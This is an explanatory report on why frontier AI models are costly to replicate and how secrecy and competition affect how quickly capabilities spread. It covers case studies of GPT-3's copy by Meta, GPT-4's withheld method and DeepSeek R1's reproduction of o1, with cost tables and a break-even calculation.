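# How High Replication Costs and Competition Limit the Spread of Frontier AI Capabilities

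## Why frontier models are expensive to copy, and why their makers guard them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable hardware and software. Most frontier developers therefore keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which receives customers' requests and returns the model's answers. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

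Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more actors, whether they build, copy, buy or steal it. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and a given follower matching it. Governments and security teams care about the lag because a model that can find holes in software helps both the people who want to patch them and the people who want to break in, and those patching want time to work before attackers have the same capability. During the lag, the developer can charge for something nobody else sells. High costs and secrecy both lengthen the lag, but they are not equally hard to get around.

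### What a copy costs

Replication cost is everything a developer must spend to match a capability someone else already has. It includes compute (the computing power used to train, test or run a model), staff, data and failed experiments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with advisers from more than 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

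Compute is the best-measured expense. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organization Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper chips would explain most of the gap: performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, and 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4. Even a well-funded developer needs about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data center.

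In an older study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found slower cost growth of 2.4-fold a year, but they measured from 2016 to the end of 2023, so the two figures describe different periods. They estimated that the final training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $40 million, and warned that any single estimate could be off by a factor of three or four. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, which puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That is far less than the more than sixtyfold increase that 3.5-fold annual growth would have produced over the same period. One plausible reason is that developers now disclose so little about their newest models that outsiders cannot estimate their cost. If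 so, the most expensive run cost more than public data show.

The $40 million estimate for GPT-4 covers electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the training run used up. The same team estimates that buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, and a newcomer that cannot rent enough chips faces a cost closer to that.

The final training run is the smaller part of the cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) calculated how much of three companies' spending on compute for research and development went to the runs that produced released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. The rest went to things like smaller-scale trial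 runs, synthetic data (training material that software generates) and models that were never released.

A follower could save the most here. If it already knows which ideas work, it can skip the search and pay for little more than the final run, which on OpenAI's 2024 numbers would be a tenth of the compute bill. If this is right, followers should put a larger share of their compute spending into final runs than leaders do, but of the two followers, only MiniMax clearly does. Its share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, one of which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo training runs lowers the share to about 12%, which is an underestimate because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right with only three companies. Both followers were fairly clearly still paying for many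 experiments of their own.

Staff costs are harder to estimate, mainly because so much of the pay is in stock. Cottier and colleagues studied four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B) and estimated that research staff, stock included, made up 29–49% of the development cost, hardware 47–65% and energy 2–6%. A follower may pay less for similar people. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts a junior research scientist's pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

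More recent accounts put compute well ahead of pay. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 spending of the three companies that allow it, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the other two:

| Spending, millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
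| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | – | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Training data used to be text from the web, which is cheap. A growing share now consists of reinforcement-learning environments, practice settings in which a model attempts tasks and gets a score. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments within a year. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that a mock-up of a commercial website for practicing clicking and ordering often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Those purchases total several million dollars, so a $1 billion budget would have to go mostly to other things or to many more of these mock-ups.

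Total compute budgets have grown fast. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is triple its 2025 budget. These figures don't separate training from serving customers, so they don't measure the cost of replicating a model. But a company that wants to stay level with these two, and not just match one model once, has to compete with budgets of that size.

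### Expensive to build, cheap to run

All this spending produces a set of weights that fits on ordinary storage drives and costs almost nothing to copy. Running a copy takes substantial hardware, but far less than training did. A large open-weight model typically runs on one or two servers with eight data-center chips each. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range Denain and Wu assume for rented chips, that costs $12 to $48 an hour.

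Serving a whole customer base is expensive, as Anthropic's $2.7 billion in the table shows, but a criminal group or an intelligence service needs only one copy that works well enough for its purpose.

The cost of training limits who can build a frontier model, but it does very little to limit who can use one whose weights have been leaked or published. Cost can hold back a hundred would-be builders for a year, and then one release or theft can give them all that model's capabilities. Nobody can reverse this. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall open weights, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily than with a closed model and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

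Someone who steals a model's weights still has to pay to run it. Modern models do better when they spend longer on a problem, and running thousands of copies for days requires a serious computing budget. A stolen model also falls behind the frontier, because the thief lacks the staff, data and chips to train the next one. For some purposes that hardly matters. A model good enough to break into a hospital's network stays good enough until the hospital improves its defenses.

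### How a rival can match a capability

A rival has roughly six routes to a capability that someone else reached first:

- It can develop the capability independently, with its own experiments and its own training run.
- It can follow published methods, from research papers down to the hints in a product announcement.
- It can use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one, sometimes including the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while working out an answer.
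- It can hire people who worked on the original and remember what failed.
- It can steal the weights, the code or the training recipe, through hacking or with an insider's help.
- It can download the weights, if the developer has released them.

The last route and theft of the weights both leave the follower with only the cost of running the model. A follower that develops a model independently saves almost nothing, but it does know that such a model is possible, which can be worth a good deal. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a clear example, though it is not a general-purpose model. Within seven months of its appearance, and before DeepMind had published the details, a small academic team had built a rival called RoseTTAFold from a high-level outline of the design. Epoch AI puts the accuracy scores at 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold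 2, and estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half the training compute.

Distillation saves training compute and data, but it needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot by itself take a follower past the leader. Published methods and new hires mostly reduce the number of experiments a follower has to run. A follower that learned all of a rival's techniques on release day would still have to train its own model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep working during that time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, even by combining all these shortcuts. Reaching last year's frontier is much easier.

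### Why developers guard their models

Frontier development has enormous fixed costs. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which first published the company's audited accounts, reports that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, compared with $2.65 billion on the cost of revenue, much of which is the cost of serving customers. For 2025, TechSpot reports $19.18 billion for research and development, which exceeded the company's total revenue, and $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue. Research spending is the same however many customers a model attracts, and the developer has to recover it from the margin on each sale. A copier that avoids this spending can charge less and still make money.

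While only one developer offers a capability, it can base the price on what the work is worth to the customer. Once two or three companies offer it, the price falls toward the cost of running the model. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, describes companies throughout the industry looking for a moat, or lasting protection from competitors. It leaves open how much of the market will go to cheap, interchangeable models that are merely good enough.

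Investors add to the pressure. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus that American companies file before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. Investors on that scale are mostly paying for future profits, which depend on rivals staying behind. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

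Developers also guard their research ideas, which may be the most valuable thing they have to hide. Model weights are out of date within a year or so, but a better training method carries over to later models. If nine-tenths of the compute budget goes on finding out what works, a single sentence from a departing researcher could be worth as much as a large number of chips. Economists use the word "spillover" for knowledge that one company produces and others benefit from without paying. The usual worry, which goes back to Kenneth Arrow, is that companies will do too little research if competitors get the results for free.

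Companies benefit from research spillovers from others working on similar technology, but the effect is far too small to offset a tenfold gap in compute. Epoch AI cites one economics paper in which a 10% rise in research spending by such companies is associated with a 2–3% rise in a company's own market value. The leaders benefit from spillovers too, since they read everyone else's papers and hire their staff.

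### Why they sometimes share

Secrecy has disadvantages for developers too. Researchers build careers on published work, so a company that forbids publication has to compensate them, usually with money. Publication also earns a reputation that is hard to get any other way, because outsiders can check the claims. And when a developer releases a model, people it doesn't pay find the model's faults, adapt it to uses the developer never thought of, and sometimes make it faster or cheaper. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made this last argument for open models in a 2024 essay.

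Companies that earn their money from something other than AI models have the strongest commercial reason to share them. CNAS lists four markets for AI: businesses, consumers, governments, and a company's own internal use, such as improving its ad targeting. A company that builds a model for internal use gives up few sales by releasing it. A company that sells chips or rents out computers may profit from releasing a model, since cheap models increase demand for machines to run them on. A company whose only product is its model has much more to lose.

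Even that kind of company cannot hide everything, because it has to sell access to earn money, and a competitor could train on any answer it sells. It could keep its strongest model to itself or offer it only to a few chosen customers, but it would lose the revenue from a wide release.

### A break-even example

Some invented numbers help to show what a lead is worth. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop, which is about what a $300 million final run would imply at OpenAI's 2024 ratio. Suppose it then earns $500 million a month, after the cost of running it, until a rival matches it, and nothing from then on. With a lead of *L* months, the profit in millions of dollars is

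500 × *L* − 3,000

and this is zero when *L* is 6. The developer needs a six-month lead to break even. If a rival matches the model after four months, the developer has earned $2 billion and is $1 billion short. That is not a far-fetched case, given that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026 on the index in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

In this setup, each extra month of lead is worth $500 million. The developer should be willing to pay up to that amount to extend its lead by a month, whether through tighter security, retention bonuses for the staff who know the most, or turning away customers it suspects of copying its model.

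The example's biggest omission is what the developer earns after a rival matches its model, which is rarely nothing. Suppose the model still brings in $200 million a month once a rival has caught up in month four. The developer then earns the missing $1 billion over the next five months and breaks even in month nine. An extra month of lead is now worth only $300 million, the difference between monthly earnings before and after the match, so secrecy is worth less too. There is some reason to think that these later earnings are large. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a piece of investor research, gives leads on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) a half-life of six to twelve months, but argues that the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which customers have built into their software pipelines and compliance procedures, so a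 slightly better test score is not enough for a rival to displace it.

The calculation also assumes that the $500 million a month is what remains after running costs. According to press reports that Epoch AI used, Anthropic kept about 40% of its revenue after those costs in 2025. If the $500 million were revenue at that margin, only $200 million a month would remain, and the necessary lead would grow to 15 months. However, much of the $3 billion probably went to research that will also serve the next model, so charging all of it to this one somewhat overstates its cost.

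The next model will also cost more. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a successor one year later will cost $10.5 billion and must earn $1.75 billion a month to break even within the same six months. So far the money has been coming in, at least for Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion against that expense for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz puts revenue for the third quarter alone at $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month across all its products.

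## GPT-3 and GPT-4: from a published method to a secret one

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (also called weights). The paper described the model's architecture (the layout of its neural network), the training procedure, and the hyperparameters, which are settings a developer chooses before training starts. OpenAI kept the weights and the training code to itself and sold access through its API, so nobody else could download the model. But anyone with enough chips and engineers could try to build the same model using the paper.

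Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, is the fullest account of what happened next. Cottier, who later led the study that estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, spent roughly 500 hours in 2022 working out how other developers came to have models like GPT-3. His account covers GPT-3 and eight similar models and draws on public documents and on interviews or emails with about 30 people. Many of the numbers are rough, and Cottier gives most of them a 90% confidence interval, a range that he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

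His best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019 and that OpenAI could have published the paper about four months sooner. A senior OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held the paper back, and that the wait was tense because a rival might publish first.

### Seven months to a better model, 23 to a copy

DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, responded fastest. In December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, it finished training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that outperformed GPT-3. Outsiders heard about Gopher only a year later, when DeepMind published a paper that Cottier thinks could have come out nine months earlier. Both labs seem to have waited partly to put off wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks the two delays significantly slowed the spread of such models, but he didn't estimate by how much.

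DeepMind had a head start because it was already scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, according to Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019. He told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push."

Between May 2021 and April 2022, Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel, Inspur and Baidu in China, and Google announced models on a similar scale to GPT-3. Microsoft and Nvidia jointly announced another, Megatron-Turing NLG, in October 2021. These companies built larger models, or models for Korean or Chinese, or changed part of the design, rather than trying to copy GPT-3. A company that can afford to build GPT-3 can usually afford to build something a bit better, which is more useful and gets more attention.

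Cottier counted a model as a replication only if its developer trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. The first model to meet that definition was OPT-175B, which Meta released in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Few developers were trying to make an exact copy, so the delay reflects low demand for one as much as the difficulty of making it.

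Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote in *OPT* that they wanted outside researchers to be able to study a model of GPT-3's class. Meta gave the full model's weights to researchers who applied, under a noncommercial license, and released smaller versions more freely.

### Why the copy was cheaper

Meta's version cost far less than the original. These are Cottier's estimates, with his 90% intervals for the costs:

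| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total compute, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the sevenfold drop in the cost of the final run came from better chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, and Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s, the V100's successor. Google's cloud rented out the A100 in 2022 at a price similar to the V100's. The V100 can do at most 125 trillion operations a second and the A100 312 trillion. Meta also kept its chips busier. Cottier cites reported utilization (the share of a chip's top speed that a developer actually gets) of 21% for GPT-3 and 47% for OPT-175B, though he warns that developers may not all measure it the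 same way. Multiplying speed by utilization gives about 26 trillion useful operations a second per chip for OpenAI and 147 trillion for Meta, 5.6 times as many.

The $1.7 million figure looks reasonable. A later Meta paper, *LLaMA* (2023), lists 809,472 chip-hours for OPT-175B, or about $2.10 per chip-hour. Electricity use fell by less than cost did, from 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3 to 324 for OPT-175B, according to *BLOOM* (2022), a paper on another model of this size.

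The total-compute row can't show whether Meta skipped experiments that OpenAI had to pay for, because Cottier assumed the same ratio of total compute to final-run compute for both models. He put it at about three, with a range of two to five, based on one expert's opinion and his own judgment. Zhang and colleagues estimated that trial runs, comparison models and downtime roughly doubled the carbon emissions of Meta's project. If spending rose in proportion, Meta's total was nearer $3.4 million, a bit below Cottier's range. That fits the idea that followers spend less on experiments, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the ratio for GPT-3.

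Meta largely reused GPT-3's published architecture and hyperparameters. Cottier estimates that knowing the hyperparameters saves about 8% of the total compute for a replication (1–20%), or about $440,000 in this case. He also guesses that Meta would have finished only two weeks sooner if OpenAI had released its training code, since a company with Meta's money and engineers depends less on other people's code. Both savings are small compared with those from the new chips.

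GPT-3's paper also left out much of what Meta had to learn. Over two months, hardware failures forced Zhang and colleagues to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. Several times the model's error rose sharply, and they had to resume from an earlier saved copy with smaller adjustments to the weights. Meta published its logbook of the run, which few developers had done.

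The next copy could have been cheaper still. In March 2022 DeepMind reported that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Training compute is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. By DeepMind's formula, a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens should reach the same error with a third of the compute. Cottier put the cost of that run at $290,000 for a developer with its own chips, and at $960,000 for one that rents them. The first figure is about a fortieth of what he thinks OpenAI paid, though two models with the same average error can still differ in what they do well.

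### Who managed it, and who did not

Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this class from the two years after the GPT-3 paper came from a company with more than $10 million and a serious machine-learning business, either alone or working with universities or a government. He found no case where a university, a small group or a government lab had built one alone. BLOOM, released in July 2022, came from BigScience, an open collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, and French state agencies provided about €3 million of computing for it. Tsinghua University built GLM-130B with chips paid for by the company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

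Most others lacked compute. Cottier estimates that for the average project, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (3–81 times) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw training text. The next constraint was a shortage of skilled people, which money could partly make up for. He thinks that with $10 million for compute, about four people with two years' combined experience could have replicated GPT-3, since they could afford to waste some of the money, but that with $2 million only the top three to seven labs could have done it.

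Google and DeepMind already had the chips and the staff. According to Cottier, they lacked the conviction that a much bigger language model would be worth the money. His best guess is that learning about GPT-3 sped up both by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. If he is right, OpenAI helped these two rivals most by showing that the approach worked.

EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time volunteers, is the clearest example of a group that knew the method but lacked the resources. It ran the only other project Cottier found that set out to copy GPT-3. CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted to test its hardware, lent it chips for free. In February 2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman et al.) presented a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. To the group's knowledge, it was then the largest model of its type with public weights. The group took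 its hyperparameters from the GPT-3 paper because it didn't have enough compute to search for its own.

They stopped at that size because CoreWeave could not supply enough chips, partly for lack of money and partly because of a worldwide shortage. Sid Black, the main contributor, told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skills to build the full-sized model. Cottier was more doubtful because the team had never faced the problems that appear at that scale, and Meta's 35 restarts lend some support to his view.

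Cottier estimates that once BLOOM's weights were public, someone running it on rented chips could generate 150 million English words in a day for $240. The same amount of text from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API would have cost $4,000. Setting BLOOM up would have taken a strong computer-science graduate about three months, so it was only worthwhile for someone who wanted a lot of text or didn't want OpenAI to see it.

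### Was OPT-175B really as good?

OPT-175B averaged about 2% lower accuracy than GPT-3 on 14 benchmarks, so it only just met Cottier's definition. This is a bit circular, since Cottier chose the 2% limit partly because Meta described the two models as comparable.

OPT-175B's detailed results were weaker than its average suggests. When the prompt contained no worked examples, Zhang and colleagues found that it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks, did worse on three and gave erratic results on three more, where the test sets were very small. When the prompt did contain examples, its average score lagged behind GPT-3's. This shortfall matters because learning from a few examples was the ability that had made GPT-3 famous. Some of the gap may come from differences in testing, because on one task Meta couldn't reproduce OpenAI's published score even with GPT-3 itself. OPT-175B also handled direct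 instructions badly and tended to repeat itself, and its makers called the technology premature for commercial use.

One possible cause is the training data. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) puts OPT-175B's dataset at about 66% the size of GPT-3's.

The copies did much worse in a small outside trial. In *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation* (2023), 53% of OPT-175B's outputs were degenerate, for example because the model just repeated the prompt. The figure was 71% for BLOOM, 57% for GLM-130B and zero for GPT-3. The trial used a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, so it isn't a fair comparison with the 2020 model. But it does show that Meta had copied a product OpenAI had already improved on, which a paying customer would have noticed in 2022.

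Cottier has since said that he probably would not count OPT-175B as a successful replication if he were starting the study again. In that case, the 23-month estimate is too short. The next candidate is GLM-130B, which Tsinghua announced in August 2022, 26 months after the GPT-3 paper. He thought it was probably better than GPT-3, but he had spent only about two hours on it and suspected its makers of picking their best results.

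### GPT-4: what OpenAI stopped publishing

When Cottier finished his study in December 2022, he estimated a 70% chance that the leading developers would publish less from then on. Three months later, on March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam where its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the standard design for language models) that was trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned using human feedback. It gives no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction, or training method. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models."

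OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune (2023) that the company was secretive about GPT-4 primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment." The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes him telling The Verge that GPT-4 was "not easy to develop" and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. His safety argument was mostly about the future. He said that if AI is going to become extremely powerful, giving it away makes no sense, and Fortune (2023) also quotes him as saying of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong."

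OpenAI also feared that launching GPT-4 would set off a race in which developers cut corners on safety, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the release. It hired forecasters with good track records to predict what would make such a race less likely. They favored waiting another six months and launching with less publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI added that recent launches had shown that reducing publicity has a limited effect, especially when the public can try a new capability for itself.

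Both motives were reasons for OpenAI to stay silent, so its silence can't show how much each one mattered. The best evidence available is Sutskever's own ranking, and he put competition first.

OpenAI did not become more secretive about everything. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a retrospective, credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent by presenting benchmark results, safety findings and known limitations together. Rivals could also learn something from the section on scaling. OpenAI fitted the curve

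*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

to a series of small models, where *L* is a model's error, *C* is its training compute and *c* is the error that no amount of compute removes. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. OpenAI plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own total, so nobody could read off how much it had used. But any competitor wondering whether a bigger model would still be a better one had the answer. For Google and DeepMind in 2020, that had been the missing piece.

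### How long GPT-4's lead lasted

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a benchmark in which they write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Anthropic's closed model Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4 by March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release. No open-weight model matched GPT-4 until Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4's release. That delay was four times the average gap that Epoch AI has measured in 2026.

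The lag is somewhat longer on other tests. SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into one score and found that Llama 3.1 405B had only caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4. On that score, no open-weight model reached the frontier until December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o, an improved GPT-4. This suggests that open-weight models matched the original GPT-4 between 16 and 21 months after its release.

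### Did secrecy slow anyone down?

If publishing the method had been what mattered most, GPT-4 should have kept its lead for longer than GPT-3 did. On most ways of counting, it didn't:

| Months | GPT-3 (method published) | GPT-4 (method withheld) |
|---|---|---|
| From announcement until a rival announced a better closed model | 16 (Megatron-Turing NLG) or 18 (Gopher) | 12 or fewer (Claude 3 Opus) |
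| From announcement until comparable weights were available | 23 (OPT-175B) or 26 (GLM-130B) | 16 to 21 (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek V3) |
| From when the model first existed until comparable weights were available | about 31 or 34 | at least 23 to 28 |

The last row accounts for the time OpenAI had each model before announcing it. OpenAI says it had been working on GPT-4's behavior and launch plans since early August 2022, so some version of the model existed by then. The only count with the opposite result is Cottier's seven months, which ends when DeepMind finished training Gopher rather than when it announced the model. Anthropic hasn't said when it finished training Claude 3 Opus, so the same count can't be made for GPT-4.

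The obvious explanation is that interest and funding grew. In 2020 few companies believed in very large language models. By 2023 nearly all did because of ChatGPT, and their budgets had grown accordingly. Anthropic alone spent $433 million on computing that year, almost nine times Cottier's estimate of the cost of the whole GPT-3 project.

Two other OpenAI models support the idea that cost matters a great deal. OpenAI published papers on both and at first withheld the full weights, as it did with GPT-3, but both were much cheaper to match. GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, needed about a hundredth of the compute, and graduate students at Brown University copied it in 2019 with free computing from Google. Much smaller organizations soon produced Stable Diffusion, a competitor to the image generator DALL-E 2. Cottier notes that Stable Diffusion took about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, on chips up to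 six times as efficient, so training it may have cost about one thirty-sixth as much.

This doesn't prove that secrecy made no difference, because the table compares different achievements. Meta set out to copy GPT-3's architecture, and Cottier could check the result against a published design. For GPT-4, a match means only similar benchmark scores, by whatever method. Under Cottier's definition, nobody outside OpenAI could show that they had replicated GPT-4, because they don't know its architecture. Matching a model's scores is easier than copying it faithfully, so GPT-4's lead would look shorter even if secrecy had helped to protect it.

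Conditions also changed between the two cases. Rivals in 2023 had more money, better chips and three more years of published research, including DeepMind's work on model size, and some had former OpenAI staff. With GPT-4, OpenAI kept secret what it had added to a large body of public knowledge, and that addition may have been small. Given their advantages, rivals might have matched a fully published GPT-4 in eight months instead of twelve. Secrecy would then have delayed them by four months, and the dates we observe would be the same. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's o1, whose method was also secret and which had a capable open-weight competitor after only four months.

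Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 are better evidence than the comparison with GPT-4 because they address the effect of publication directly. They suggest that the published hyperparameters saved a replicator about a twelfth of its compute, and that Meta lost about two weeks because the code was unpublished. But they are one researcher's estimates for one model, made when papers mostly disclosed settings that a good team could have found for itself. A paper that disclosed a new training technique could save a rival much more.

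## From o1 to DeepSeek R1: a hidden method reproduced in months

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, in which it can spot its mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that, with one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, while GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time, solved about 12%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 also beat the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited for comparison.

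OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. It published two graphs showing that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and also rose with more time to think. It did not disclose which problems it used, how it scored the attempts, or how much compute the training took.

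OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning traces. Users saw a model-written summary, and API customers paid for hidden text they could not read. Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI wanted to monitor the model's unedited thoughts without showing users text that it had not trained to follow its policies. It also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons, since a rival could have trained a model on the traces. It published a few complete examples, which showed what the reasoning looked like but were far too few to train on.

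### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025, with its weights and a paper describing the method. The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), starts from V3-Base, a model DeepSeek had just trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token, which makes it much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests.

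They first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone. Each round of training went like this:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same problem.
2. A program scored each answer. For mathematics it compared the final result with an answer key, and for programming it ran the code against a set of tests. Answers also earned credit for following a set format.
3. The program compared each score with the average for the group.
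4. Training made the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

The comparison in step 3 is

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean) / standard deviation

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of answer *i*. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems have to be hard but not hopeless. The older standard method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, replaces that model with the group average.

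After 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's AIME score had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had shown it how to check its work, but words such as "wait," "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning. The reasoning was hard to read, though, and mixed English with Chinese.

To make R1, the team went back to V3-Base and trained it on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another DeepSeek model had tidied up. A second round of reinforcement learning included a reward for sticking to one language. The resulting model then generated many solutions. The team kept about 600,000 good ones, added 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks, and trained V3-Base on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. The whole process used only about 80,000 problems with checkable answers.

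R1 matched o1 on mathematics and competitive programming, but not on everything:

| Test | o1 (December 2024 version) | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

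DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. R1 fell furthest short on factual recall, which improves little with practice at solving problems.

The four months may overstate how long the reproduction took. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) mentions training V3 on the outputs of an R1-series model, so DeepSeek had a working reasoning model within about three months of o1's announcement. But DeepSeek had a head start, much as DeepMind did with Gopher, and a company starting from nothing would have needed longer. Its researchers had invented GRPO for mathematics in early 2024, and V3-Base was probably well under way by September.

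### What the $5.6 million counts

People often quote $5.6 million, or roughly $6 million, as the cost of R1. The number comes from the V3 report and covers only V3. A revised version of the R1 paper gives the additional cost of R1:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
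| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1, including R1-Zero and training data | 147,000 | $0.294 million |
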